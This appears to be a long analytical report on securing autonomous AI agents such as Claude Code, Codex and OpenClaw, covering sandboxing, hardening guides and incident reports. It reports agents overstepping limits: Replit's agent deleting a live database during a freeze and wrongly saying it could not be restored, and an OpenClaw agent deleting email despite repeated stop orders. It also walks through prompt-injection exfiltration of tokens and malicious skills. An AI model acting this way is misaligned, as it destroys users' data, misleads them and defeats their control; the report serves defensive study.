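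A sandbox doesn't protect the credentials a user puts inside it, so the advice covered those too. Willison recommended giving the agent access to test systems, where it can do limited damage, and setting a tight budget on any credential that can spend money. For one experiment, he wanted Claude Code to deploy applications repeatedly to Fly.io, a hosting company, and measure how long they took to start. He created a separate Fly.io organization for the experiment, set a $5 budget, and issued a key that worked only in that organization. The agent could then use the key freely within those limits. This form of least privilege takes the user a few minutes to set up and requires no approval prompts afterwards.

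The developers had reached much the same position. Bolin had already written in the Codex help text in June that the option was only for sandboxed environments. Anthropic, in a passage headed "Safe YOLO mode", told users to skip permissions in a container without internet access. Willison seems to have found that passage only after publishing his post, because he added it in an update that begins "It turns out". If one of the best-informed writers on the subject had missed the official advice, most ordinary users probably had too.

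The economist who blogs as paulgp later argued more strongly, in *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, that whether YOLO mode is acceptable depends entirely on the environment, not on how much one trusts the model. An agent launched from the user's home folder without a sandbox can reach login keys, passwords for online services and every other project on the machine. I think "entirely" goes too far, because a model that makes fewer mistakes does less damage in any environment, but the environment is the part a user can inspect.

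Whether the compromise reduces harm depends on what the people who follow it would otherwise have done. Moving to a container has almost no downside for someone who was going to skip the prompts on an unprotected laptop. Someone who had been reading each prompt carefully is swapping one protection for another, and may end up worse off if the container is badly set up. If Willison was right about option 3, the first group was much larger.

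### The lethal trifecta

A sandbox with an open network connection can still leak everything inside it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published in June, explains when this happens. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three abilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written;
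- some way to communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if the agent has access to secrets, reads text from anyone besides its owner, and can send data out. This rule covers only theft, and an agent with no network connection can still delete a folder.

In his October talk, Willison showed an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated against OpenHands that August. Rehberger wrote a web page that asked the agent to help with "debugging" by searching its environment variables (settings that often hold passwords and keys) for GitHub access tokens, encoding whatever it found, and opening a web address with the result attached. Opening the address delivered the tokens to the site's owner. The attack didn't need to escape from a container, because the tokens were already inside and the agent had an ordinary web connection.

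For this reason, Willison calls controlling files the easy part of sandboxing and controlling the network the hard part. Cutting the connection prevents the theft, but it also blocks legitimate tasks such as downloading a software package or reading a manual. The usual compromise is to allow only listed sites. Claude Code's new sandbox did this by sending all traffic through a program that checked each destination.

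However, data can also leak through a permitted site. Willison's June post describes an attack on GitHub's official connector for agents, a single tool that could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes that other people can see). An attacker could write malicious instructions in an issue and collect the private data from a pull request, even if the agent were allowed to connect only to GitHub.

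In the 2026 version of OpenAI's Codex, commands have no network access by default, and web searches use stored copies of pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to text that attackers have recently planted. The `--yolo` option removes the sandbox and the network restrictions, and switches searches to live pages. A user who turns it on only to stop the approval prompts also completes the trifecta on any machine that holds private data. OpenAI's *Command line options* says to use it only in an "externally hardened environment", and the company warns that even in a container, a malicious project can steal whatever is there, including the user's Codex credentials.

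Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is therefore the more reliable half of the advice, because it still works when the network rules fail. Willison (2026), in *136 posts tagged “claude-code”*, has since described an "external sandbox", in which the agent runs outside and only the code it executes runs inside. This could keep the model's API key away from that code, which an ordinary container could not do for AutoGPT's users.

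Some readers of the October talk thought this missed a larger problem. In the comments on *Living Dangerously with Claude*, matthewdgreen pointed out that the agent's code eventually leaves the sandbox. If an attacker has taken control of the agent and nobody reviews what it writes, the owner may later publish the attacker's code or run it with full network access. Another commenter fairly called this tangential to a talk about running agents safely, but the objection is correct. A sandbox limits what the agent can affect during the run, so someone still has to review the code afterward, and there is usually more to review when the agent has been left alone for an hour.

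Willison also argued that using more AI to detect attacks can't be a real defence, because it doesn't work every time. Anthropic has since taken a partly opposing approach, announcing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automatic classifier would replace routine approval prompts on most of its plans.

### Two accidents without an attacker

The best-known losses of 2025 involved no prompt injection. In July Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent then generated a message saying the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. He concluded that users had no way to enforce a freeze on such a tool. Amjad Masad, Replit's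 chief executive, apologized and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and each file it moved overwrote the previous one. Gupta concluded that the agent should have checked the result of each command before running the next.

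Approval prompts might not have saved Gupta's files, since each command would have looked reasonable to someone who also believed the folder existed. A container on Lemkin's own computer would not have protected a live database that the agent had permission to change. Willison's advice to give agents only test credentials applies directly to Lemkin's case, but he published it two months later. Two publicized accidents are too few to establish how often agents destroyed data, and people who lose a few files and have a backup seldom write about it.

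Backups were the simplest remedy. The Gnosis Research Center tells Claude Code users to save their work often with version control, which records each state of a project so that they can return to it. According to Google, Gemini CLI can take a snapshot of the project before the agent changes files. OpenAI makes a project's version-control records read-only in Codex's normal sandbox, so the agent can't easily damage the history along with the work. These measures suit programmers, who work mostly with files they can restore, but they do much less for someone who connects an agent to a mailbox, because a backup can't unsend a message.

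## November 2025 to February 2026: OpenClaw spreads, and users write its safety guides

OpenClaw took the same kind of agent out of programming and into people's mail, calendars and chat accounts.

### From Warelay to OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer and founder of the software company PSPDFKit, began OpenClaw in November 2025. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a WhatsApp relay that he built as a weekend project with Claude Code. He published it as Warelay and by early January had renamed it Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Steinberger recalled in the announcement of the OpenClaw name that Anthropic's lawyers had "politely asked us to reconsider". The project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after a brainstorm on Discord, and OpenClaw on 30 January.

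The new names made safety advice harder to follow because commands and file names changed too. Auth0's *Securing OpenClaw* (2026) noted the latest name at the top of its checklist but still told readers to edit `clawdbot.json` and run `clawdbot security audit`.

On 30 January, Steinberger reported that OpenClaw had more than 100,000 GitHub stars. Weidener and colleagues found over 179,000 by 10 February, and Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars and 600 contributors on 15 February. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars, nearly a third more than AutoGPT had in November 2026, though stars don't measure installations.

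*Agents Unleashed* dates OpenClaw's take-off to a late-January post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January, brought more publicity. OpenClaw was also easy to like because owners could message the agent from an app they already used, and it would do things on their computers. People on social media called it "AI with hands", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

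Steinberger also promised control, with the slogan "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." Security Boulevard's *The 'Absolute Nightmare' in Your DMs* (2026) reported that some users bought Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, to run models at home and keep their data off corporate servers. A separate computer can also protect the files on its owner's laptop. But these buyers wanted privacy from companies, and a new Mac mini does little to isolate an agent once its owner has signed in to all the usual accounts.

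### What the agent could reach

As of 30 January, OpenClaw's developers warned in their security guide that the agent could run any shell command, read and write files, use the network and, if the owner had linked WhatsApp, message anyone. It could also control a browser and run commands on a paired Mac. One folder in the owner's home directory held chat credentials, keys for the AI models and transcripts of past conversations. The research firm Gartner called the risks "unacceptable", and Security Boulevard noted that OpenClaw often stored credentials in plain text.

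Two design choices made OpenClaw harder to supervise than a coding agent. Chua's *Who is OpenClaw for?* describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, even if nobody has sent it a message. It might therefore read a hostile email while its owner is asleep. The agent also keeps its memory in text files that it loads on every run, so an instruction an attacker plants there could reappear in later conversations.

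OpenClaw's developers had written safety advice before the agent became popular. By 6 January, they had described running such an agent as "spicy" on the project's security page and acknowledged that no setup was perfectly secure. They also described how, on the project's first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to run `find ~`, which lists everything in the user's home folder, and the agent posted the whole list to a group chat. A "trust hierarchy" on the same page gave Steinberger full trust and strangers none, and ranked "Mario asking for find ~" below strangers.

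Small groups teach their members how to behave through stories like this one, about somebody they know. This works less well once a hundred thousand people who have never heard of Mario have joined. By 30 January the developers had added an audit command that checks an installation for common mistakes, along with advice to start with the smallest access that works, "then widen it as you gain confidence". The advice is sensible for a careful user, but it also treats wider access as the normal next step.

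### Shadow's warning

In late January, a maintainer known as Shadow wrote on Discord that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't understand how to run a command line.

AutoGPT's developers had made users responsible for every loss, but Shadow went further and asked some people to stay away. Others gave similar warnings. *You Want to Try OpenClaw. Here's How to Not Wreck Yourself* (Vaughn, 2026) told readers nervous about setting up a virtual machine to wait six months. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot Moltbot OpenClaw Fiasco* advised everyone except developers and security professionals not to install OpenClaw. In Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, a journalist who had tried the software called it unsafe for anyone without serious technical expertise.

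Somebody following the discussion would therefore have known the rule and seen that experienced people approved of it. That meets part of Bicchieri's definition of a norm, but not the part about expecting censure. Other users don't see a beginner install OpenClaw at home. There is little sign that they criticized people for trying, and the clearest rebuke from these weeks was aimed at someone who had written a guide.

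Shadow's warning is best read as an attempt to limit who used OpenClaw, but its test was too easy. Installing OpenClaw took one pasted line, which its developers introduced with "Works everywhere. Installs everything. You're welcome." Chua argues that many people with enough skill to install the program did not understand the security implications. Those people would have passed Shadow's test. Steinberger's announcement that week described the project as "open to everyone". By mid-February the founder of ai.com was advertising a version for people "without any technical skills", although Willison suspected that the product didn't exist yet.

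### Five guides compared

Someone who wanted to run OpenClaw carefully that winter could choose among many hardening guides. Five of them show the range:

- OpenClaw's developers wrote the official guide.
- Anderson (2026), in *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked*, wrote for the blog of DefectDojo, which sells software for managing security flaws.
- Vaughn is a security consultant.
- Auth0 sells login and authorization services, and its checklist ends by promoting its product for AI agents.
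- Lucktemberg, in *How to Harden OpenClaw Security*, wrote a guest post for another writer's newsletter. He runs Next Kick Labs and writes about AI security. His guide has 32 steps in three tiers, and he tells most people to stop after the second.

Most of these users were security professionals, and two of the guides appeared on the websites of companies that sell security products. Amateurs wrote guides too. McEachen & Co.'s *How to Set Up OpenClaw on a Dedicated Mac Mini* opens with "I'm not a security expert."

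| Step | OpenClaw | Anderson | Vaughn | Auth0 | Lucktemberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machine or server | Separate user account on a shared computer | Virtual machine or isolated Mac mini | Spare machine, virtual machine or rented server | Anything disposable, including a container | Rented server or old hardware |
| Separate accounts | Separate phone number | Own email, calendar and AI account | No primary email or financial accounts | Separate credentials for the agent | Throwaway accounts only |
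| Local-only gateway | Yes, by default | Only in the long checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited tokens | Keep secrets out of the agent's reach | Spending limit, no production credentials | Passwords that work for one app | Read-only and short-lived | Read-only where possible (tier 2) |
| Sandbox | Optional, advised for untrusted content | Only in the checklists | Virtual machine only | Yes | Tier 3 |
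| Skill review | Restrict who can change skills | Not in the main guide | Read the code first | Not covered | Read all the code (tier 3) |
| Approval for irreversible acts | Available, but off by default | Not in the main guide | Not covered | Yes, for listed commands | Tier 3 |

The guides agree most on where to run the agent and who can connect to it. Some of this agreement comes from a shared source, the official page. DefectDojo's *The OpenClaw Hardening Checklist*, the long companion to Anderson's guide, follows that page closely on network settings and the choice of model, in places almost word for word. The same rule appearing in five guides is therefore weaker evidence that it works than five independent judgements would be.

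The guides agree much less on skills and approval. Lucktemberg covers both in his third tier, so a reader who takes his advice and stops at the second never sets up manual approval and checks skills only in a monthly audit. Auth0 gives the most detailed advice on credentials and none on skills, which may partly reflect its business.

### What each step protects, and what it leaves open

Running OpenClaw on a separate machine protects the files and saved passwords on the owner's main computer from bad commands, malicious skills and injected instructions, but it doesn't protect a mailbox connected to the agent. Lucktemberg puts the price of a rented server at about $4 a month. Because a rented server has a public internet address, he has readers set up a firewall before they install OpenClaw. A hijacked agent on a machine at home could attack other devices on the same network, so Anderson and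 Vaughn both suggest putting the machine on a guest network.

To protect the mailbox, the owner has to keep the agent out of it. Anderson gives the agent its own email address and forwards only selected, non-sensitive messages. An attacker who takes over the agent then gets only the forwarded messages. But the owner has to sort the mail first, which many people wanted the agent to do. Lucktemberg's list of things never to connect includes primary email, bank accounts, password managers and work accounts. Anyone who follows this advice cannot use OpenClaw to clear their primary inbox, one of the main uses in its marketing.

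Anderson claims that an isolated agent still provides "80% of the value with 0% of the risk to your critical systems". He gives no basis for either number. His examples are summarizing public web pages, writing code for the owner to review, and using public profiles to prepare for meetings, all of which an ordinary coding agent or chatbot could do.

Access tokens with limited permissions reduce what an attacker can do with the accounts that remain connected. A read-only token for a mailbox stops the agent from deleting anything, but the agent can still read a password-reset link and send it elsewhere. Spending limits matter more for OpenClaw than they did for AutoGPT, because the default heartbeat runs the agent 48 times a day even if its owner asks for nothing. Chua mentions hearsay about bills of $500 to $2,000 a day.

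A local-only gateway prevents strangers on the internet from connecting to the agent's controls. Vaughn thinks this alone stops most of the attacks that researchers had demonstrated. Users shouldn't have had to change anything, since the official guide lists this setting as the default. But Weidener and colleagues repeat a security firm's claim that thousands of control panels were online because OpenClaw listened on every network address by default. Either way, the setting doesn't stop prompt injection, because the agent can fetch a hostile email itself. It also doesn't block the owner's browser, which runs on the same machine. Vaughn describes a flaw, fixed in late January, that let a malicious web page take over an installation.

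The built-in sandbox limits the damage commands can do, but its settings were easy to misunderstand. According to OpenClaw's January guide, the setting for where commands run defaulted to "sandbox" while the sandbox itself was off, so commands ran directly on the host without approval. A user who checked only the first setting would have wrongly concluded that commands were sandboxed.

OpenClaw's page of 6 January described the typical choice as a sandbox mode called "non-main", which ran group chats in containers but left the owner's main session with full access to the computer. This protected against strangers in group chats but left a large gap for email. If the owner asked the agent in the main session to summarize the morning's email, the agent would read every stranger's message outside the sandbox.

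Skill review is meant to catch malicious add-ons. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had uploaded a test skill called "What Would Elon Do" to show how easily someone could publish a malicious one. The public registry held more than 5,700 skills by early February, and Lucktemberg quotes the registry's notice that it had no moderation process. Vaughn's rule is not to install code that you can't read. It's a good rule, but most of the people who need it can't read code. A review also covers only the version that the user read, and OpenClaw can load changes to a skill during a session.

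Approval prompts are the only step in the table that guards against an agent misunderstanding its owner. Auth0 recommends that the agent ask for confirmation before deleting files, changing permissions, installing software or touching credentials. Its list leaves out sending a message, which is probably the most common irreversible action a personal assistant takes. But as late as May 2026, OpenClaw's security page described running commands without approval prompts as "intentional UX" for an agent with a single trusted owner.

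### Is Docker enough?

AutoGPT's users had treated a Docker container as the safe choice. Anderson rejects this for OpenClaw because software sometimes breaks out of containers and OpenClaw is meant to interact with the system around it. He wants users to run it in a virtual machine, so that a hijacked agent would destroy a virtual disk instead of a real one.

Others were less strict. Auth0 accepts a container as one of several disposable environments. Lucktemberg prefers Podman, an alternative to Docker that can run containers without administrator rights, but adds it only in his third tier, on a machine already separate from the owner's own. Even Anderson (2026) published a short version on the same day, *The OpenClaw Hardening Checklist*, for those who wanted to improve their security "in minutes". It relies on the built-in sandbox and standard container settings.

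He is right that a virtual machine is the stronger barrier, and anyone who must run the agent on a laptop with saved passwords should use one. But he cites no case of an OpenClaw agent escaping a container, and most of the attacks these guides describe don't require an escape. An agent that forwards invoices from a connected mailbox does the same damage in a virtual machine as in a container.

How a user sets up Docker also matters more than it might seem from the argument. OpenClaw's developers offered two arrangements, and "use Docker" could mean either. In one, the whole gateway runs in a container, so the agent can reach only what the owner shares with it, but the container also holds the chat credentials. In the other, the gateway stays on the host and only the agent's tools run in containers, which keeps the credentials apart from the commands. Lucktemberg goes furthest, giving the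 OpenClaw container no direct internet access and sending its traffic through a filter that allows only listed sites. This limits where a hijacked agent can send stolen data, which a virtual machine does not do by itself.

Advisers also suspected each other's motives. Nodus Labs (2026), which sold a guide to running OpenClaw on one's own computer, assured readers that its writer was not "an influencer sponsored by a cloud hosting service" and would not tell them to buy a Mac mini either.

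### Safer use or false confidence

The sharpest argument about the guides took place in the comments of Modern Mom Playbook, a newsletter whose author, Anastasia, had published a detailed guide. A critic said her advice to connect the machine by Ethernet and turn off Wi-Fi made nothing safer, and accused her of playing "a very dangerous game" by giving such advice at all. She replied that the cable was one layer among several and that she wasn't advising people to use OpenClaw. The guide was meant to show how much effort safer use takes, she said, "precisely so that most readers conclude the cost outweighs the benefit".

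At least one reader concluded the opposite. This person had wiped a computer for OpenClaw but hesitated to install it, and wrote that the article was "giving me the confidence that it's time to just try it". The guide had made a cautious person likely to use OpenClaw, though on an empty computer, a precaution most beginners didn't take. One comment can't show how often this happened.

Lucktemberg defends his guide as harm reduction. He argues that warnings had not stopped people from installing OpenClaw on their main computers with default settings, so it was better for them to have some protection. He compares this to giving gloves to people who are already juggling chainsaws. The writer who published the guide was one of these users. He was running three agents every day and admitted that he was still working through the steps.

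Whether harm reduction works depends on how many people a guide attracts who would otherwise have stayed away. Suppose the guide removes a fraction *e* of the risk for everyone who follows it, and that new and existing users start with the same risk. Total harm rises only if the guide attracts more than *e*/(1 − *e*) new users for each existing user who follows it. A guide that removes 80% of the risk would have to attract more than four newcomers per existing follower to do net harm. If it removes only 20%, one newcomer for every four existing followers cancels the benefit. Lucktemberg's case therefore depends on his steps working well and readers completing them.

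Some instructions may not have worked even for readers who copied them exactly. Anderson's quick checklist tells users to set `sandbox_mode: true`, but the developers' page of 6 January used `agent.sandbox.mode` with named options. Lucktemberg sets the gateway's address with `host`, while the official guide uses `bind`. If OpenClaw ignored settings it didn't recognize, the gateway would still have been local by default, but the sandbox would have stayed off while the user believed it was on. Lucktemberg ends each tier with commands that check the result, including one that shows the address the gateway is using.

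The work put some people off, as Anastasia intended. Lucktemberg estimates that all three tiers take seven to nine hours, or twice that for someone learning along the way, plus up to an hour of maintenance each month. He tells readers who find a step too hard that OpenClaw may not be for them. But he also provides a script that does the whole setup in 10 to 15 minutes. More people will finish with the script than by hand, but they will get the protections without finding out whether they could maintain them.

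## January to April 2026: incident reports and how the project responded

The hardening guides had mostly warned about possible problems, but from the last days of January users and researchers also reported actual incidents. Four became known well beyond OpenClaw's users. They involved malicious skills on ClawHub (the project's public registry), an exposed database at Moltbook, a dating profile that a student's agent made for him, and an agent that kept deleting email while its owner told it to stop. Three of the four led to software changes within days, but none appears to have changed what a new OpenClaw installation lets the agent do by default.

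### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers began uploading malicious skills around 27 January. Secure Blink counts at least 14 by 29 January and more than 230 by 1 February, including copies on GitHub. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security firm Koi, then checked the registry with help from his own OpenClaw agent. SC Media reports that they examined all 2,857 available skills and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign.

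That is 12% of the skills Koi checked. Bitdefender, another security firm, found about 17% in the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42. Both figures are rough. By another count from early February, the registry had more than 5,700 skills, so either it doubled within days or Koi saw only part of it. But the skills were public, so other researchers could open them and see what they did.

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, examined a malicious skill called "yahoofinance", which a user had reported in a GitHub issue. It was presented as a tool for stock data but did nothing with stocks. Its instructions told the owner to install a helper program first. On Windows this was a download from the attacker, and on a Mac a command that fetched and ran a script from the attacker's server. OpenClaw loaded the instructions as if the owner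 had written them, and the agent passed them on to the owner. An owner who trusted the agent would then run the command themselves. OpenClaw's approval prompts and sandbox couldn't stop that step because it happened outside the agent. Running OpenClaw on a separate machine would at least have kept the malware away from the owner's main files.

On 2 or 3 February, the project first added a way for users to report suspicious skills. Later that month it began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, which checks files against many antivirus programs, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported. According to OpenClaw's announcement, a language model also reviews what each skill does. ClawHub then approves the skills that pass, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans every skill daily. The project also made Jamieson O'Reilly, who had uploaded the "What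 Would Elon Do" test skill, its lead security adviser.

Scanning changed a default in the registry rather than in the agent. It gave people who had never read a hardening guide some of the protection that Vaughn had told readers to get by reading the code. OpenClaw called scanning "not a silver bullet", because a malicious instruction in plain English contains no virus for a scanner to detect.

Later data show how much a single scanner misses. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May. The registry's automated review, which drew on all three, judged 206 of the skills malicious, and VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those. The review judged another 25,504 skills, or 38% of the total, suspicious. If ClawHub still put a warning on every suspicious skill, more than a third of its skills carried one, and many users probably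 learned to ignore it. Koc and one co-author work for the OpenClaw Foundation, and the other four work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. People had separately confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but the team released only the registry's automated verdicts.

The two counts used different tests, so the gap between the 206 and Koi's 341 doesn't show that the registry became safer. Koi later raised its total to 824 as the registry grew. None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill or what they lost.

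### The exposed Moltbook database

On 31 January, researchers at the security firm Wiz looked at Moltbook, the social network for agents that had opened three days earlier. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that they found a database key in the site's public code within minutes. Sites built this way normally publish such a key and use access rules to limit what it opens. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone could read and change the whole database. Its founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" for the site and had left the coding to AI.

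The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained OpenAI keys in plain text. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC, and Moltbook closed the last hole at 01:00, after four rounds of fixes. O'Reilly had found the same problem independently.

This is the best documented of the four cases. Wiz published its method and a timeline, and it proved that strangers could change posts by editing one. Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had copied the data first.

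For OpenClaw's users, an attacker's ability to edit posts was at least as serious as the leak. Thousands of agents read Moltbook, so a prompt injection in a popular post could have reached many of them at once. A local-only gateway would not have protected them. Spending limits would have helped with the leaked keys, as would replacing the keys afterwards.

OpenClaw's developers had nothing to patch because Moltbook was a separate service. Moltbook secured its database, but users whose keys had been in it still needed to be told about the leak and replace their keys.

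### The MoltMatch profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to see what it could do. The agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site for agents, and began screening matches. The news agency AFP published his story in mid-February. Luo said in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) that he was looking for love, but the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

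AFP quoted the profile, so it clearly existed, but the only source for what Luo asked for is Luo himself. The wording matters because an agent told to join "other platforms" has arguably followed instructions when it joins a dating site. Li and colleagues call this harmful misoperation.

The same AFP story covered a worse case, in which one of the site's most popular profiles, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who told AFP that she had no AI agent and used no dating apps. A professor quoted by Taipei Times (2026) thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw itself. Readers of that entry would take both cases for accidents, although this one was most likely deliberate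 impersonation.

Ethicists debated who was liable, but no patch or changed default seems to have followed. A patch could probably have helped only by making the agent ask before opening an account in its owner's name. Auth0's checklist had recommended approval for several kinds of action that winter, but did not list opening accounts among them.

### Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X on 23 February that her agent had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She had tested it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her answer. She then gave it the same job on her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

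Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and every tool result adds more, so when a session grows too long, the program replaces the older text with a summary. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that her instruction was lost as a result.

Willison reproduced her screenshot of the chat. In it, the agent runs one deletion command after another, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue tells it to stop three times within about two minutes, first with "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continue. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut it down there.

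The screenshot is good evidence of the commands and the ignored messages, but the explanation is Yue's own, and she was not certain of it. In replies collected in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files but might have missed one.

Accounts of the damage vary even more. Windows Central reported that the agent deleted hundreds of messages. At Mobile World Congress, a technology fair in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford said it had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete her emails. One comment in the agent's commands mentions moving old messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have recovered most of them.

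The project responded within about two days. OpenClaw's (2026) release notes for version 2026.2.24 list new phrases that make the agent stop at once, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", some of which work with or without exclamation marks. The notes do not mention Yue, but two of the phrases match her messages word for word. The phrase still had to be the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" is not among the examples.

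This patch makes an emergency easier to end but doesn't address its cause. Yue had put her safeguard in the conversation, so it worked only as long as the model remembered it. With an approval setting, the program checks the setting before each command, regardless of what the model remembers. OpenClaw already had such a setting, which would have paused the agent before its first deletion, but the developers had left it off by default.

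In its apology, the agent wrote that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show the plan, get approval, and then act. OpenClaw reloads its memory files on every run, so this rule was less likely to disappear than an instruction in the chat, but the model could still fail to follow it. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. That was probably the most useful part of her account for other users, because the developers' official advice was also to start small and widen access later.

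### A flaw that got past the local-only gateway

Owners who followed the guides could still be exposed by a mistake in OpenClaw's code. The best-known example is CVE-2026-25253, which researchers at DepthFirst found in late January. If an owner clicked a malicious link, OpenClaw's control page could send the owner's access token to an attacker, who could then use it to change the sandbox settings and run commands on the owner's computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates it 8.8 out of 10, or "high".

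GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that a local-only gateway did not prevent this attack because the connection came from the victim's own browser. The attacker could then loosen the sandbox, so a single click could undo two of the recommended precautions.

The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before the first press reports, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. On 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw's exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept) in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), meaning there was a working demonstration but no known attack. The patch protected only users who installed it, whether or not they had read a guide.

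### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, collected 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April and divided them into three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by 16 February, 150 more came by the end of that month, and another 247 came by mid-April. The daily rate rose from about four in the first wave to between twelve and thirteen in the second, then fell to about five in the third, which lasted much longer.

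| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | Link the agent, the owner and the tools | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat adapters | Receive messages from Telegram, Slack and other apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command rules | Decide which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | Handle files, the browser and commands | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent's tools to a container | 39 | 8.3% |
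| Skills and plugins | Load add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's input | Combines instructions, messages and files | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | Host system, model provider, links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

One kind of mistake recurred across OpenClaw's chat adapters. An owner can list the people allowed to instruct the agent, but in Nextcloud Talk, a chat app, OpenClaw accepted either a person's permanent ID or their display name, which users can change. A stranger who changed their display name to "alice" could therefore instruct an agent that trusted Alice. Thirteen advisories describe variants of this error in different apps. The developers had written a test to confirm that matching by Telegram username worked, and since the fix that test has checked that such matching fails.

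The command rules had a different weakness. OpenClaw checked the text of a command, but the computer might interpret that text differently. For example, the rules blocked one option of the `sort` command by its full name but allowed an abbreviation that `sort` treats the same way. A user's carefully set up allowlist might therefore have been weaker than it appeared.

The sandbox finding matters most for the hardening guides. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that isolation "was never enforced by the framework itself". OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, so the protection came entirely from Docker. Users with ordinary settings still got Docker's normal isolation, but a malicious plugin or an altered settings file could share a sensitive folder with the container, or even give the container control of Docker. The developers' fix added 691 lines of code, including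 a list of folders that the sandbox must never share. An AutoGPT user had made a similar complaint about that project's Docker configuration in 2024.

### Why more advisories may mean more scrutiny

AutoGPT's developers published three advisories on one day in July 2023. OpenClaw had more than 150 times as many in eleven weeks, but it was almost certainly not 150 times as dangerous. The number of published advisories depends on how many flaws a program has, what share of them people find and report, and what share of those reports the maintainers accept. Only the first of these has much to do with danger, and the other two changed a lot between 2023 and 2026.

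Far more people were looking for flaws in OpenClaw. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that "every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy", and AI tools had made it much easier to search code for flaws. The number of reported flaws in the chat adapters fits this explanation. It rose from 35 in the study's February snapshot to 119 in April, and the adapters probably did not become three times as dangerous in the meantime. Once researchers had found a mistake in one adapter, they had good reason to look for it in the other fourteen.

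A published advisory also usually comes with a fix, so each one can make updated installations safer. The security newsletter tl;dr sec called the speed of discovery "heartening" and guessed that it had made tens or hundreds of thousands of people safer. It gave no basis for the number, but the reasoning is sound for users who update.

More scrutiny doesn't make the flaws harmless. The maintainers had accepted these reports as real, and 54 of the 121 gateway advisories were rated high or critical. These ratings can also understate the danger because they treat each flaw separately. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, none rated critical, that together let an attacker who could influence the agent run any command on the host. Attackers can also use an advisory to find weaknesses in machines whose owners have not updated.

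The later counts suggest that the peak had passed. Steinberger reported 535 published advisories by 30 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 by 15 May, an increase of between four and five a day. The slowdown could mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were looking. Totals also depend heavily on how advisories are counted. *ASTELD* (2026), a survey of autonomous agents, cites public trackers that recorded just over 100 in the first five months after OpenClaw became famous.

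### How the maintainers sorted the reports

The maintainers published advisories for a minority of the reports they received. By Steinberger's figures, people submitted 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, and the maintainers closed 746 of them as invalid. They closed reports marked "critical" at the highest rate, 95 of 109. Steinberger mocked one type of report in which people claimed, in effect, that the agent was vulnerable to people running commands because it runs commands.

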